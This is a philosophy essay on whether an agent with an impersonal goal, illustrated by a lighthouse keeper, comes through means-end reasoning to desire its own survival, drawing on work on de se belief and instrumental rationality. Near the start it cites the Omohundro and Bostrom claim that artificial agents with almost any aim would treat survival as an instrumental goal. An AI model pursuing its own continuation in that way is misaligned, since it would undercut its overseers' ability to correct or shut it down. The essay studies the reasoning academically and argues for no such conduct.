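# Does means-end reasoning give an agent a genuine desire for its own survival?

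## The argument from an impersonal goal to a wish to survive

Means-end reasoning is reasoning from something one wants to what would bring it about. A person who wants a soda, and believes the machine in the corridor sells them, puts coins in the slot. She seems to acquire another want, to put the coins in, which she would not have had if she hadn't wanted the soda. Philosophers of mind and action disagree about what this further want is, what produces it, and whether a rational person could do without it.

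Many writers apply the pattern to an agent that cares only about some state of the world in which it plays no part, and that believes this state will come about only if it survives. They conclude that the agent will want to survive, even though its goal is not about itself. The best-known example is the claim by computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and philosopher Nick Bostrom that survival is an instrumental goal for artificial agents with almost any aim. But the reasoning belongs to the general theory of desire and applies to humans as well as machines.

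### Desires, beliefs and what moves an agent

The argument assumes Humean, or belief-desire, psychology, a picture of the mind that philosophers trace to David Hume. On this picture, desires set an agent's ends, and beliefs about how things are and what leads to what guide the agent towards those ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have described the difference by comparing beliefs to statements and desires to commands. A false statement fails to match the world, whereas the world does not yet match an unfulfilled command. Philosophers still dispute what the comparison means literally.

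An agent needs both a desire and a belief to act. Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason alone never moves the will. Reasoning can show that one thing causes another, but this doesn't move us if we care about neither. When we do care, "the impulse arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". Desire alone isn't enough either. Thomas Nagel, quoted in Finlay's *Motivation to the Means* (2023), observed that thirst alone would never get anyone to put a coin in a slot, since that also takes some understanding of money and vending machines. Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* gives a modern version of the theory, in which action requires a desire and requires no mental state besides a desire and a means-end belief.

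Nagel and Christine Korsgaard, whom Finlay calls rationalists, hold that a desire for the end cannot by itself explain why a rational agent is motivated to take the means. On their view, the agent must also be able to respond to a norm of reason that does not depend on her desires. Their disagreement with the Humeans matters to the argument about survival because that argument relies on the step from desiring an end to being motivated to take the means.

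Hume also supplied the standard example of how one desire depends on another. If a man is asked why he exercises, Hume wrote in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, he will answer that he desires to keep his health. If asked why he desires health, he will say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason, because he does not hate it for the sake of anything else. Hume added that the man may also say he needs his health for his work, his work for money, and money for pleasure, and that he can give no further reason for wanting pleasure. Hume thought such a series of reasons must stop somewhere, since it is impossible for one thing always to be desired for the sake of another.

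The man's aversion to pain is a final desire (also called "intrinsic" or "ultimate"), which is a desire about something for its own sake. His desire to exercise is instrumental. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, defines an instrumental desire as one that another desire and a means-end belief rationally explain, a definition that both sides of the later disputes can accept. It leaves open whether the desire to exercise is a further item in the man's mind or is, as Michael Smith holds, "nothing over and above" the desire and belief that explain it. Either way, the final desire and means-end belief that explain the instrumental desire are its base.

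A desire can be both final and instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a father who wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep. A desire can also have more than one base. The man in Hume's example wants health both for his work and because sickness hurts, so he might still want it after he retires. When a desire has only one base, Hume expected it to depend on that base completely. He held that willing an action as a means is "only secondary", and that I become indifferent to the action once I discover it would not produce the effect I wanted.

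### Wants that leave the agent out

A desire is impersonal if it is not about the person who has it. Finlay's example is the desire that the Chicago Cubs win the next World Series. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, in effect gives a test for such desires. Many people prefer that the Axis should have lost the Second World War even if they themselves would then never have been born. They are ranking outcomes in which they do not exist, so their preference can hardly be about how things go for them.

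The test matters because one influential theory implies that there are no impersonal desires. David Lewis proposed that every desire is ultimately about oneself, so that to want it to be warm is to want to be someone who inhabits a warm world. Nolan objects that a person can want her loved ones to flourish in a world that does not contain her, and that no description of what she wants *to be* captures this desire. If Lewis were right, a wish to survive could not be an agent's first desire about itself, because all its earlier desires would also have been about itself. Nolan's cases are good reason to take impersonal desires at face value.

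De se attitudes are attitudes about oneself as oneself, and "I" is the natural word for expressing them. *De Se Attitudes and Action* (Ninan 2019) gives the example of the desire that *I* avoid harm. A case of Nolan's shows why a name would not do as well as the pronoun. Two amnesiacs, D and E, wake in wards that look exactly alike. Each learns that he is one of the two, and that D faces hours of painful surgery. Each then hopes "I am not D". Neither is hoping that D is not D, which would be absurd, and E is not hoping that E is not D, which he already knows.

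A self-locating belief is a de se belief about who, where or when one is, such as "I am D". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) contrasts such beliefs with beliefs about how the world is in itself, and compares a person who lacks them to someone who has a complete map without the "you are here" arrow. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped and dealt with his own sack only when he realised that *he* was the shopper.

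### The lighthouse keeper

Suppose a lighthouse keeper is alone on a rock that no boat can reach before spring. Her one final desire is that the lamp burn every night until then. She would be just as satisfied if the lamp tended itself, and she would prefer a winter in which the lamp burned and she had never been born to one in which she was warm and fed but the lamp was out. By Nolan's test, her desire is impersonal. But she knows that the lamp does not tend itself and that nobody else can reach it, so she believes "it will burn only if I live through the winter".

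No actual keeper is like this. Hume listed "the love of life" among the instincts that nature implants in us, and most people who want to survive a winter want to do so without thinking of any further purpose. Guillot and O'Brien go further and argue that to grasp that an event involves *me* is already to have a reason to care about it, and that this concern is more than seeing oneself as useful for other ends. If they are right, the imaginary keeper has a reason that she fails to feel. The example still works, because it requires only that a mind like hers be possible. Since she lacks the love of life, any wish she has to survive must come from her goal for the lamp.

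The argument that she does have one can be set out in five steps.

1. The keeper has a final desire, and an impersonal one, that the lamp burn every night until spring.
2. She has a de se belief that the end depends on her survival: "it will burn only if I live through the winter".
3. A rational agent who desires an end, and believes that something else must be so if the end is to come about, desires that other thing as well.
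4. So the keeper, if she is rational, desires "I survive the winter".
5. So she will act to protect herself. She will ration her food, and in a gale she will keep off the outside gallery.

Steps 1 and 2 describe the case and are true by stipulation. Step 3 is a transmission principle, which specifies when a desire for an end brings with it, or rationally requires, a desire for the means. Hume had one in mind when he wrote that our aversions and propensities "extend themselves to the causes and effects" of their first object. In *Précis of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2018) defends a more exact one as an empirical claim about human beings. On his account, reasoning creates a desire that M, as its conclusion, if and only if it combines a desire that E with a belief that M would raise the probability of E. Reasoning removes the desire that M, again as its conclusion, if and only if it breaks up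 such a combination.

Sinhababu's version fits the keeper if we add the unstated premise that she has some chance of success. She believes that the lamp will burn *only if* she lives, but her living might not help the lamp, because there might be no oil. Since the lamp is certain to go out if she dies, the chance that it burns until spring equals the chance that she lives multiplied by the chance that it burns given that she lives. Raising her chance of living therefore raises the lamp's chance of burning, provided that the second figure is above zero and that whatever keeps her alive does not lower it. If she knew that the oil had run out, she could still hold the belief in step 2 with complete confidence, but surviving would not help her keep the lamp lit.

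Calling survival a "means" raises a further problem. Exercise is something Hume's man does, whereas surviving the winter is mostly something that happens to the keeper if she does other things, such as eating and staying indoors. Her survival is a facilitating condition, meaning anything that helps an end come about, whether or not it is an action the agent takes. Finlay distinguishes desires *to* do something from desires *that* something be the case. A transmission principle restricted to actions would give the keeper desires to eat and to stay indoors, but not the desire that she survive. The argument therefore needs a principle that covers conditions as well as actions. Sinhababu's does, because M can be any state of affairs that the agent thinks would make the end more likely.

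Philosophers disagree about how much there is to explain when wanting an end leads someone to want the means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is relatively little mystery about where instrumental desires come from, because means-end reasoning automatically produces them in a rational being who already wants the end. Nagel, however, found it mysterious that thirst could make someone want to put a coin in a slot to get a drink. They disagree partly because there are two questions to ask. A psychologist may be content with a mechanism that usually works, but Nagel wanted to know why wanting the means is rational and not just common.

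### What the argument leaves open

Accepting the five steps means answering three separate questions, and a person could answer yes to one and no to another.

The keeper's goal contains no "I", so her reasoning can yield a desire about herself only if her belief supplies the "I". Ninan considers, without endorsing it, a schema of practical reasoning in which this happens: "If I φ, then p"; I desire that p; so I should φ. Here φ is an action and p is the end, which can be entirely impersonal. The keeper's reasoning has the same form, with a condition in place of the action. But suppose that a blow to the head makes her forget who she is, and that she now believes only that the lamp will burn if and only if the keeper lives. By the same transmission principle, she would desire that the keeper survive, and she might go from room to room looking for the keeper in order to protect her, much as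 Perry went looking for the shopper.

Someone could accept that the thought "I survive the winter" comes to govern what the keeper does and still deny that she wants to survive. The resulting state might instead be a plan or a mere disposition to behave in certain ways. Whether it is a desire depends on whether desire is essentially a matter of action, pleasure, seeing something as good, or something else.

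The remaining question is whether step 5 depends on step 4. The word "so" suggests that it does, as though the desire to survive were what keeps the keeper indoors. Finlay lists three ways a desire for an end might motivate an agent to take the means. One, the only one that matches the numbered argument, is that the desire for the end and the belief about means produce a separate desire for the means, which then moves the agent. Another is that, once the belief is in place, the desire for the end moves the agent directly, without a desire for the means. A third is that people have a standing desire to take the means to their ends, whatever those are. This third account fits the keeper badly, because a standing desire to take the means to *her own* ends would be a desire about herself that she had before she thought about the lamp, and the example allows her only one desire that does not derive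 from another.

A serious rival explanation is that the keeper's goal motivates her to protect herself directly, without first producing a desire to survive. Besides his principle about reasoning, Sinhababu holds a principle about action, on which someone is motivated to do A if and only if she desires that E and believes she can make E more likely by doing A. The keeper wants the lamp to burn until spring. She believes that a fall from the gallery would kill her and that the lamp would go out if she died, so she believes that keeping off the gallery in a gale makes the lamp more likely to stay lit. By the principle about action alone, she is motivated to keep off. Sinhababu accepts both principles and would say that she also wants to survive, but this explanation of her motive needs only her desire for the lamp to burn and her beliefs about how her survival affects it.

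If that is right, someone could reject step 4 and still expect everything that step 5 predicts. Suppose a fisherman with a telescope sees the keeper bar the door against a storm. He may reasonably expect her to protect herself again the next night, but he hasn't learned that she wants to live. Even if he had proof that she has no such desire, he could not conclude that she will walk out onto the gallery.

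## Where the "I" in the derived desire comes from

The keeper's goal is about a lamp, but the desire that the argument ends with, "I survive the winter", is about her. That alone is no reason for suspicion. Someone who wants a soda comes to want coins in a slot because of her beliefs about how the machine works, and the "I" could likewise come from the keeper's beliefs about the lamp. But it could enter her reasoning at more than one point, and each requires different assumptions. It is also not obvious that she needs a desire with an "I" in it if all she has to do is stay off the gallery in a gale.

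### What makes the goal impersonal

The "I" might have been in the goal from the start. How people word their goals is poor evidence, because someone who says "I want the lamp to burn" may want to be the one who keeps it burning. A better test, due to Nolan, is how a person ranks outcomes in which she never exists.

The test separates wanting there to be no avoidable suffering from wanting not to be in a world that contains any, a desire Nolan calls "cosmic squeamishness". If a person with each desire imagines a world full of massacres in which she was never born, the first may well feel distaste, while the second has nothing to object to. On David Lewis's account, to desire something is to want to have a certain property oneself. This account doesn't distinguish the two desires, because nobody can have the property of inhabiting a world from which she is absent.

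A squeamish keeper would want to inhabit a world in which the lamp burns until spring, and would not care about lamps in worlds without her. Nolan imagines a humanitarian who hallucinates that God will give her a prize if she agrees never to have existed, and he points out that her answer may depend on whether the prize is universal happiness or an Axis victory. If the prize were a lamp that tended itself all winter, the original keeper would agree never to have existed, but the squeamish keeper would have no reason to.

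In an ordinary winter the two keepers might behave identically. Nolan considers the reply, on Lewis's behalf, that when we choose, we already know that we exist, so every outcome open to us is one in which we exist at some time. He grants that the self-regarding model is good enough for some purposes, but thinks the difference can still show in what people regret, and sometimes in what they choose. His hunch is that a person who merely wants to be in a world without poverty is more likely to take an opportunity never to meet the poor than a person who wants there to be no poverty.

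Even the squeamish keeper does not start out wanting to survive. Suppose she died in January and the lamp burned on until spring. She would still have lived in a world where it burned all winter, which is what she wanted. The "I" in "I want to be in a world where the lamp burns" requires only that she exist at some time, whereas "I survive the winter" requires her to last until spring. If she instead wanted *to tend* the lamp until spring, her survival would be part of what she wanted from the beginning, because that goal fails if she dies, whatever happens to the lamp. The original keeper has no such goal, so if she comes to want to survive, her beliefs must have added survival to what she wants.

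### Two routes from the lamp to the self

One way to reach the desire is to work out whose survival the lamp depends on, and then recognise oneself. Call this the substitution route:

- She desires that the lamp burn until spring.
- She believes that it will burn only if the keeper survives.
- So she desires that the keeper survive.
- She believes "I am the keeper".
- So she desires "I survive".

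The direct route is shorter:

- She desires that the lamp burn until spring.
- She believes "it will burn only if I survive".
- So she desires "I survive".

Both routes use a transmission principle to get from the keeper's desire about the lamp to a desire for someone's survival, and both assume that she has some chance of success. The direct route stops there. The substitution route has one more step, in which she only exchanges one way of thinking about a person for another. This step is not means-end reasoning. Eating helps to bring about the survival of the keeper, but her own survival does not help to bring it about, because her own survival and the survival of the keeper are the same event.

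That exchange requires a belief about identity. In an example of Ninan's, Diane wants to visit Mark Twain's grave. She believes that Samuel Clemens is buried in Elmira and Mark Twain in Poughkeepsie, so she will normally set off for Poughkeepsie. Twain and Clemens were the same man, but that doesn't affect where she goes unless she knows it.

The substitution route also assumes that a desire survives the substitution, which is less certain. A judge who wants a thief to go to jail may learn that she took the wallet herself while sleepwalking. She may then want to go to jail, or she may stop wanting the thief to go there. Discovering that a desire concerns oneself can end it, because it may conflict with other things one wants for oneself. Unlike most people, the keeper wants nothing else for herself, so her desire that the keeper survive faces no such conflict when she realises that she is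 the keeper.

The direct route avoids this problem, but it needs a means-end belief that is already de se. She might have reached that belief by substitution: the lamp will burn only if the keeper survives, I am the keeper, so it will burn only if I survive. But here the substitution occurs only among her beliefs, where it is ordinary inference that nobody disputes. She might also have reached the belief without any belief about who she is. Suppose a woman wakes on the rock with no memory of her name or job, and sees that the lamp needs tending and that nobody else is there. She can think "it will burn only if I live" without thinking of herself as the keeper.

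Someone could object that the substitution route just applies transmission twice, since the keeper also believes that the keeper will survive only if she herself does. A principle concerned only with raising probabilities, such as Sinhababu's, does cover that step, but it does so because it counts anything that makes the end more likely as a means, including the end itself under another name. The direct route better explains how a de se desire could arise, since it needs no special assumption about exchanging one way of thinking for another within a desire.

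### The shopper and the bear

John Perry was following a shopper whose torn sack was making a mess in a supermarket when he discovered that he was that shopper. His discovery is an example of substitution. Perry asked what he had come to believe. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, so that can't have been the new belief. Any other description would raise the same difficulty, because he could believe that the person it fitted was making a mess without realising that it fitted him. Pointing would not help either, because he could have seen himself in a mirror and thought "that man is making a mess" without realising that he was the man.

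The shopper's case does not show that "I" has a power to move people that no other word has. Ninan argues this with a variant from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. A man in a supermarket is looking for Clark Kent, to tell him that he is making a mess. He keeps passing Superman. When he realises that Superman is Clark Kent, he stops searching and tells Superman to clean up after himself. His behaviour changes just as Perry's did, although what he has learned is not about himself. Substitution works for any two ways of thinking of the same thing, whether or not one of them is "I".

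Ninan thinks another case, which he develops from a remark of Perry's, does reveal something special about de se beliefs. Al and Betty are hiking when a bear begins to chase Al. Both see what is happening, want the bear to leave, and know who is who. Al believes "if I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave". Betty agrees, and could tell him "if you roll up in a ball, the bear will leave". Their beliefs are true in exactly the same circumstances. Yet, all else being equal, Al has a motive to roll up in a ball, and Betty has no motive to do so herself.

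Betty already knows who everyone is, so no discovery like Perry's would change what she does. Whether she thinks of Al as "you", as "Al" or as "the man in the red hat", her belief about him, combined with her wish that the bear leave, gives her no motive to roll up. Ninan contrasts this with beliefs that are not de se. If Carl wants to visit Mark Twain's grave and believes that it is in Elmira, he has a motive to go to Elmira, and so does anyone else with that desire and belief. Ninan hypothesizes that many ordinary de se beliefs have no counterpart in another person that is true in the same circumstances and motivates the same action, whereas beliefs that are not de se always have one.

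Ninan uses the case to argue that a common theory of what people believe is wrong, but it also bears on what people need to desire. Al and Betty both want the bear to leave, and that desire is not about either of them. The "I" occurs only in Al's belief about what will happen if he rolls up. The shared desire and this de se belief are together enough to explain why Al rolls up and Betty doesn't.

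A real Al would also want the bear not to maul him, but Ninan's explanation doesn't depend on that. An Al who cared only about getting rid of the bear would have the same motive. The case does not rule out that Al must also form a desire to roll up before he moves, but that would be a desire about what to do, not a desire to be safe.

The fisherman with the telescope is in Betty's position. He may want the lamp to burn as much as the keeper does, and believe as firmly that it will burn only if she lives. But when the gale comes, only she bars her door. She believes "if I stay inside, the lamp is more likely to burn", and he has no such belief about himself. This is enough to explain the difference, so we need not suppose that she is concerned for herself in a way that he isn't.

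### Acting without any "I"

If the desire doesn't need an "I", perhaps the belief doesn't either. Cappelen and Dever (2017) defend this possibility in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*. In their main example, François ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation is that he realises "I am about to be shot", wants not to be shot, and believes that he won't be if he ducks. Cappelen and Dever's explanation leaves out the first person: François ducks because he believes that François is about to be shot, desires that François not be shot, and believes that François will not be shot if François ducks under the table.

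Cappelen and Dever call this explanation impersonal, but in a broader sense than the one in which the keeper's goal is impersonal. François's desire is about François and lacks only the thought "I am François". The keeper has the same kind of desire halfway along the substitution route, when she wants the keeper to survive but has not yet thought "I am the keeper". If Cappelen and Dever are right about François, an agent could stop at that point and still protect herself.

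To show how this could work, they describe an "action inventory model." An agent has beliefs and desires about people and things, herself included, all in the third person. These produce third-person intentions, such as the intention that François duck. The agent also has an inventory of the actions she can perform. She acts on intentions that match an item in the inventory, and the rest produce no action. Only François's inventory contains "François ducks," so if he and a bystander both intend that François duck, only François will act.

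Cappelen and Dever do not say that human beings work like this. They are arguing against the claim that every explanation of an action is incomplete without a first-person attitude, and one possible exception would refute it. They describe several other possible exceptions, including a robot called Robbie that has a map of the world showing Robbie as just another object, labeled "R". Its program finds the book nearest to R, closes the distance between them, and moves the book to the table. Robbie also has target maps and acts to make the world match them. Nothing in Robbie represents which object on the map it is, and Cappelen and Dever see no good reason to deny that it acts.

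The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* describes two objections to the inventory model. One, from Ninan, is that although only François can perform the action "François ducks", anyone can perform the action of ducking. If Anais shares all of François's relevant beliefs and desires, and she can duck too, the model does not explain why she runs for help instead. Cappelen and Dever reply that no theory predicts that people with the same attitudes will act alike under every way of classifying actions. For example, two people with the same beliefs and desires may differ in whether they do something dangerous because only one of them is in a dangerous place. The reply is fair, but ducking seems to be the sort of action we expect a person's beliefs and desires to explain.

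Stephan Torre objects that being able to do something is not enough to make an agent do it, even when she wants the result. In his example, David's trousers are on fire, and Susan has a magical power, unknown to her, to make him stop, drop and roll. She wants him to do so, and "David stops, drops and rolls" is in her inventory, but she does not use the power. The natural explanation is that she doesn't believe she can. Cappelen and Dever reply that people often do what they don't believe they can do. For example, an exhausted runner may finish an ultramarathon after losing all belief that she can. They suggest instead that Susan doesn't use the power because she is not in the habit of using magic, but they admit that this is not a full explanation.

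Torre's case doesn't apply to Robbie, because Robbie's builders wired its map to its limbs. The Robbie example may therefore be enough to show that action without an "I" is possible. But Cappelen and Dever offer only what they call an armchair suspicion that people often act this way.

### Bermúdez's objection and Morgan's reply

José Luis Bermúdez argues that the impersonal explanation of why François ducks leaves something out. Morgan sets out Bermúdez's three premises in *Temporal indexicals are essential*. First, an explanation does not capture an agent's reasoning if someone could have every attitude in it and still not act. Second, someone who has all the attitudes in an impersonal explanation will not act if she believes that she is not the person those attitudes are about. Third, it is always possible to have those attitudes and believe that. So François could want François to escape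 the bullet, believe that François will escape it by ducking, and think that he himself is someone else. He would then not duck, although he might shout a warning.

Cappelen and Dever reply that the first premise requires too much of an explanation. Alex wants a drink, believes that there is water in the glass, and picks it up. She would not have picked it up if she had believed that lifting it would lead to the torture of everyone on earth, yet we can explain why people drink without citing their beliefs about torture. Explanations of action assume normal conditions, and being mistaken about who one is may be abnormal. This shows that we cannot prove a belief essential just by imagining a case in which the opposite belief would stop the agent, but François's knowledge of who he is may still play a part when conditions are normal.

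Morgan replies differently. He agrees that François had better not believe that he is someone else, but argues that Bermúdez's second premise is plausible only for explanations that refer to the agent, and some explanations do not. In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, Herman closes the door because he believes that Nora is in danger, desires that she not be hurt, and believes that she will be safe if the door is closed. None of these attitudes is about Herman, and he acts on them even though he believes that he is not Nora.

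A defender of Bermúdez could say that Herman's reasoning is missing a line, and that he must also come to want "I close the door". Morgan asks why he must. People make a fist by twitching muscles in their arms, without wanting to twitch those muscles. Processes below the level of their own thinking select the means. Perhaps such processes can also select the movements that close a door, given only a desire that the door be closed. Morgan does not claim to have proved this, but he argues that anyone who denies it must explain which actions people can perform directly, which Bermúdez does not do.

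Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, explains how a desire that leaves Herman out could still lead Herman in particular to act. In an example from the philosopher Ofra Magidor, a woman whom Morgan calls Ofra intends that Oxfam receive a donation and reaches into her pocket for a banknote. She is the one who donates because the intention is hers, and one person's intention cannot directly produce another person's action. She doesn't have to choose which agent to act through, so she doesn't need the thought "I am the one to do it". But she does have to choose a time, so Morgan argues that action requires thoughts about *now*. If someone intends at 12.03 to do his exercises at some time or other, this doesn't explain why he is doing them at 12.03. By the same reasoning, the keeper could perhaps bar the door without thinking "I", but would still need some thought that now is the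 time to bar it.

Morgan's defence works only if the desire doesn't refer to the agent at all. If Ofra wanted *Ofra* to donate, we could ask why this should move her unless she knew that she was Ofra. The desire that the keeper survive has the same weakness. A keeper who has this desire but doesn't know that she is the keeper is like Perry before he looked at his own sack. She might act on a desire about the lamp that doesn't refer to her, or on a belief about herself as "I". But a thought about herself only as "the keeper" is the wrong kind of thought for her to act on, unless she is built like Robbie.

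The keeper could be like Herman. She might notice that the lamp stays lit on nights when the gallery door is shut, and shut it every evening without thinking about her life. She would then be protecting herself without any de se attitude, but only from dangers she had already connected with the lamp. If the drinking water went bad, nothing in her beliefs would link it to whether the lamp burned. A keeper who believes "the lamp will burn only if I live" can make that link as soon as she learns that the water could kill her. The de se belief therefore matters a great deal to how she protects herself, even if another kind of agent could act without one.

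### Whether the keeper needs the desire

The belief can lead the keeper to boil the water even if she has no desire to survive, just as it could keep her off the gallery in a gale. If a desire for the bear to leave and a de se belief are enough to get Al to roll up in a ball, then the keeper's desire for the lamp to burn and her de se beliefs about the water and the lamp are enough to get her to boil the water.

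Matthew Babb's view of intention might seem to restore the need for a de se desire. He argues that acting intentionally requires an intention, and that every intention is about the agent who has it, as oneself. On his view, "Jill intends that Jack go running" must mean that Jill intends to see to it that Jack goes running, because otherwise she would be making his decisions. In *Impersonal Intentions*, Morgan (2018) replies that this worry does not arise for "Jill intends that the tea be in the cup", because there is no second person whose decisions she could be making. In his later paper on temporal indexicals, Morgan adds the case of someone who intends that the birds in the garden have enough food, and hopes that there will be enough worms. If there are, the intention is satisfied even though the person has done nothing, so it can't have been an intention to see to it that the birds were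 fed.

Even if Babb is right that every intention is de se, this need not help the argument about survival. The keeper who bars the door would intend "I bar the door", which is an attitude about herself, but its object is an action. It does not follow that she also desires "I survive". The dispute over whether action requires the first person is about what someone must think in order to do something, and surviving a winter is mostly not something one does.

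The keeper does not need the desire to protect herself, but the direct route shows that she can have it. As long as transmission applies to conditions as well as to actions, her impersonal goal and her de se belief together yield a desire that is satisfied if and only if she survives. This desire is as much about her as any other, even though it grew out of concern for a lamp. But she can have it without caring about herself for her own sake. She is indifferent between a winter in which the lamp burns and she lives and one in which it burns and she dies. If the lamp goes out, she is also indifferent to whether she lives. Her survival matters to her only while the lamp's fate is still open and depends on it.

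A desire that the keeper can have but does not need might also do nothing to explain her actions. Morgan points out that a state can be present whenever someone acts without helping to explain what she does. Everyone who acts believes "I am I", for example, and this belief explains almost nothing. He adds that adult human beings easily come to know their own intentions. Someone who intends that Oxfam receive a donation will usually realise that she has to do something about it, and will then intend to donate. It is therefore hard to find a clear human case in which the de se state is absent, and easy to overestimate how much that state explains. The keeper's desire to survive could be like this. She reasons her way to it and has it all winter, but her desire for the lamp to burn and her belief that the lamp depends on her fully explain what she does.

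But the keeper's desire to survive may affect what she does even though she could have managed without it. A man who wants to catch a train, and so wants to be at the station by nine, may spend the next hour thinking only about getting to the station. His wish to be there by nine is then a good explanation of why he is running. The keeper, too, may get through a gale thinking only "I must stay alive", and not remember the lamp until morning. Her wish to survive then seems to affect what she does, unless it is just her desire for the lamp described differently. The same doubt arises about the man's wish to be at the station, and it would arise just as much if he wanted a parcel, rather than himself, to be there by nine.

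## When wanting an end requires wanting the means, and how much

Step 3 of the argument about the keeper, the transmission principle, can be read as a generalisation about how minds work. On this reading, people who want an end and see what it depends on usually come to want that too. The principle can also be read as a standard that a mind can fail to meet, so that someone who wants the end but is indifferent to the means is making a mistake, much like someone who holds contradictory beliefs.

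The two readings support different conclusions. Sinhababu's psychological principle predicts that a human keeper will want to survive, but implies nothing about minds that work differently. A requirement of rationality applies to any mind that has desires and beliefs, but the keeper might violate it, so we can predict her desire from it only if we also assume that she is rational in this respect.

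Some philosophers think the two readings are closer than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), one suggestion is that some tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of having desires or intentions at all. If a keeper showed no interest in anything that would keep the lamp lit, we might well doubt that she wanted it lit. But a tendency can have exceptions, and her failure to want her own survival could be one.

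### The instrumental requirement on desire

Philosophers have written much more about whether rationality requires people to *intend* the means to their ends than about whether it requires people to *want* them. In *Structural Rationality in Desire*, Alex Gregory (2025) defends an instrumental requirement on desire. In its simplest form, the requirement is that if you desire E and believe that M is a means to E, you desire M. For example, if you want a beer and believe that you can get one at the pub, you should want to go to the pub.

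The "should" here concerns structural rationality, which Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* explains as a matter of whether a person's attitudes cohere, as opposed to whether she responds well to reasons. Suppose someone intends to go to medical school, believes she must take the entrance exam to get in, and does not intend to take it. People who disagree about whether she should go can still agree that she is incoherent. Similarly, a shipping clerk who thinks no vessel has needed the lamp in years can see that the keeper would be incoherent if she wanted it lit, had in mind that it would go out without her, and didn't care whether she lived.

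It does not follow that she has a reason to live. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, finds it incredible that a person could give herself a reason to pursue an end just by adopting it, since the end may be pointless, stupid or harmful. Kiesewetter and Worsnip illustrate the point with a case adapted from Stephen Darwall. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver. Jo is incoherent without the intention to use a cleaver, but we needn't conclude that Jo has any reason to use one.

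Some philosophers deny that incoherence is a distinct kind of failing. On one view, which Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe, a combination of attitudes is incoherent when at least one of them must lack the support of reasons, whatever the person's situation. Critics reply that reasons sometimes permit each attitude on its own. Your reasons may permit you to go to the supermarket without requiring it, and your evidence may show that you would have to cycle there. Your reasons could then permit you to intend to go, and also permit you not to intend to cycle, but intending to go while not intending to cycle would be incoherent. Both sides can agree that the keeper's indifference to her own survival would be a fault, even though they disagree about why.

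Gregory's requirement is only about wanting the means to an end, whereas a more direct challenge, which Wallace (2001) describes in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, is about taking them. The challenge is that there is no genuine requirement to take the means to an end that one merely happens to desire. For example, a person who feels like a soda and walks past the machine has hardly made an error. But that person can still want to put the coins in while wanting even more to keep them, because wants can conflict without any irrationality. Gregory's example is a person who wants to go to the dentist and also wants not to go, which seems a sensible response to something with both good and bad sides. Likewise, the requirement gives the keeper some desire to survive, but leaves open how strong it is and what else she wants.

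### Giving up the end instead

Someone who wants to harm himself will have beliefs about how he could do it, and it would be grotesque if rationality required him to want the means. Gregory replies, as others had in the case of intention, that the requirement is "wide-scope", meaning that it applies to the whole combination of attitudes. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* states the version for intentions as a requirement either to intend the necessary means to an end or not to intend the end. Similarly, the man who wants to harm himself can meet the requirement on desires by giving up that desire.

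The keeper, too, could become coherent by ceasing to care about the lamp. This blocks one argument for step 4, which says that she will want to survive, without necessarily undermining the step itself. Rationality may require that, if she wants the lamp lit, she wants to survive. She does want it lit, but it does not follow that rationality requires her to want to survive. Broome rejects an inference of this form about reasons, and compares it with a recognised fallacy about necessity. Necessarily, if the lamp burns all night, it burns at midnight. But even if it does burn all night, it does not follow that it had to burn at midnight, because it might never have been lit.

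But step 4 needs less than this, because it is a claim about what the keeper wants, not about what rationality requires her to want. Even if the requirement is wide-scope, it follows that she wants to survive if she is coherent, still wants the lamp to burn, and still believes that the lamp depends on her. The wide scope matters when a keeper discovers that her attitudes don't fit together. She might start wanting to live, or she might lose interest in the lamp, and the requirement doesn't favour either change. The original example rules out the second by stipulating that her desire for the lamp to burn is fixed.

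### Wanting something that is not an action

The requirement gives the keeper a desire to survive only if it covers facilitating conditions as well as actions. One of Gregory's examples shows that it should. Sarah wants to avoid extreme and unnecessary pain, and she learns that other people are about to take her to the dentist, against her will, to have a healthy tooth pulled. She can do nothing about it, but she would still seem irrational if she didn't care whether they left her alone. Being left alone is a facilitating condition rather than an action of Sarah's, and her desire for it cannot affect her decisions because she has none to make.

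Matthew Bedke, in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2017), uses "means" more narrowly, for actions over which a person has some control. Barring the door is then a means to keeping the lamp lit, but surviving the winter is not. This restriction suits Bedke's question, which is how reasons for an end become reasons for particular actions, but it gives no grounds for thinking that Sarah's indifference would be reasonable.

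Intention differs from desire here. Broome's formula for the requirement to intend necessary means exempts anything a person believes will be so whether or not she intends it. In his example, the Queen intends to catch a plane at ten and must therefore be awake at six. She believes she will be awake then anyway, because she is getting up at five to feed the corgis, so she can be perfectly rational without intending to be awake at six. A healthy keeper with a full larder is in much the same position. She expects to live until spring as a by-product of eating when she is hungry and sleeping when she is tired, so she need not intend to survive.

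Broome's formula would require the keeper to intend to survive only if she came to believe that she would not survive unless she intended to. The belief would have to be de se, which Broome shows by marking the pronoun with an asterisk. A keeper who had forgotten who she was might believe that the keeper will survive only if the keeper intends to, but that belief would not make it irrational for her to lack the intention herself.

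Gregory's requirement on desire has no such exemption. The Queen may still want to be awake at six, and the thought of oversleeping may worry her, even though she doesn't need to intend to be awake then. Throughout a mild winter, the keeper can therefore want to survive without ever intending to.

### Conditions that nobody thinks about

A requirement to want every means to every end would be far too demanding. Gregory imagines someone who faintly wishes for shorter fingernails and knows that a chainsaw would shorten them. It seems absurd that she must therefore want to use a chainsaw. Beliefs raise the same problem, since nobody thinks a rational person must believe every consequence of everything she believes.

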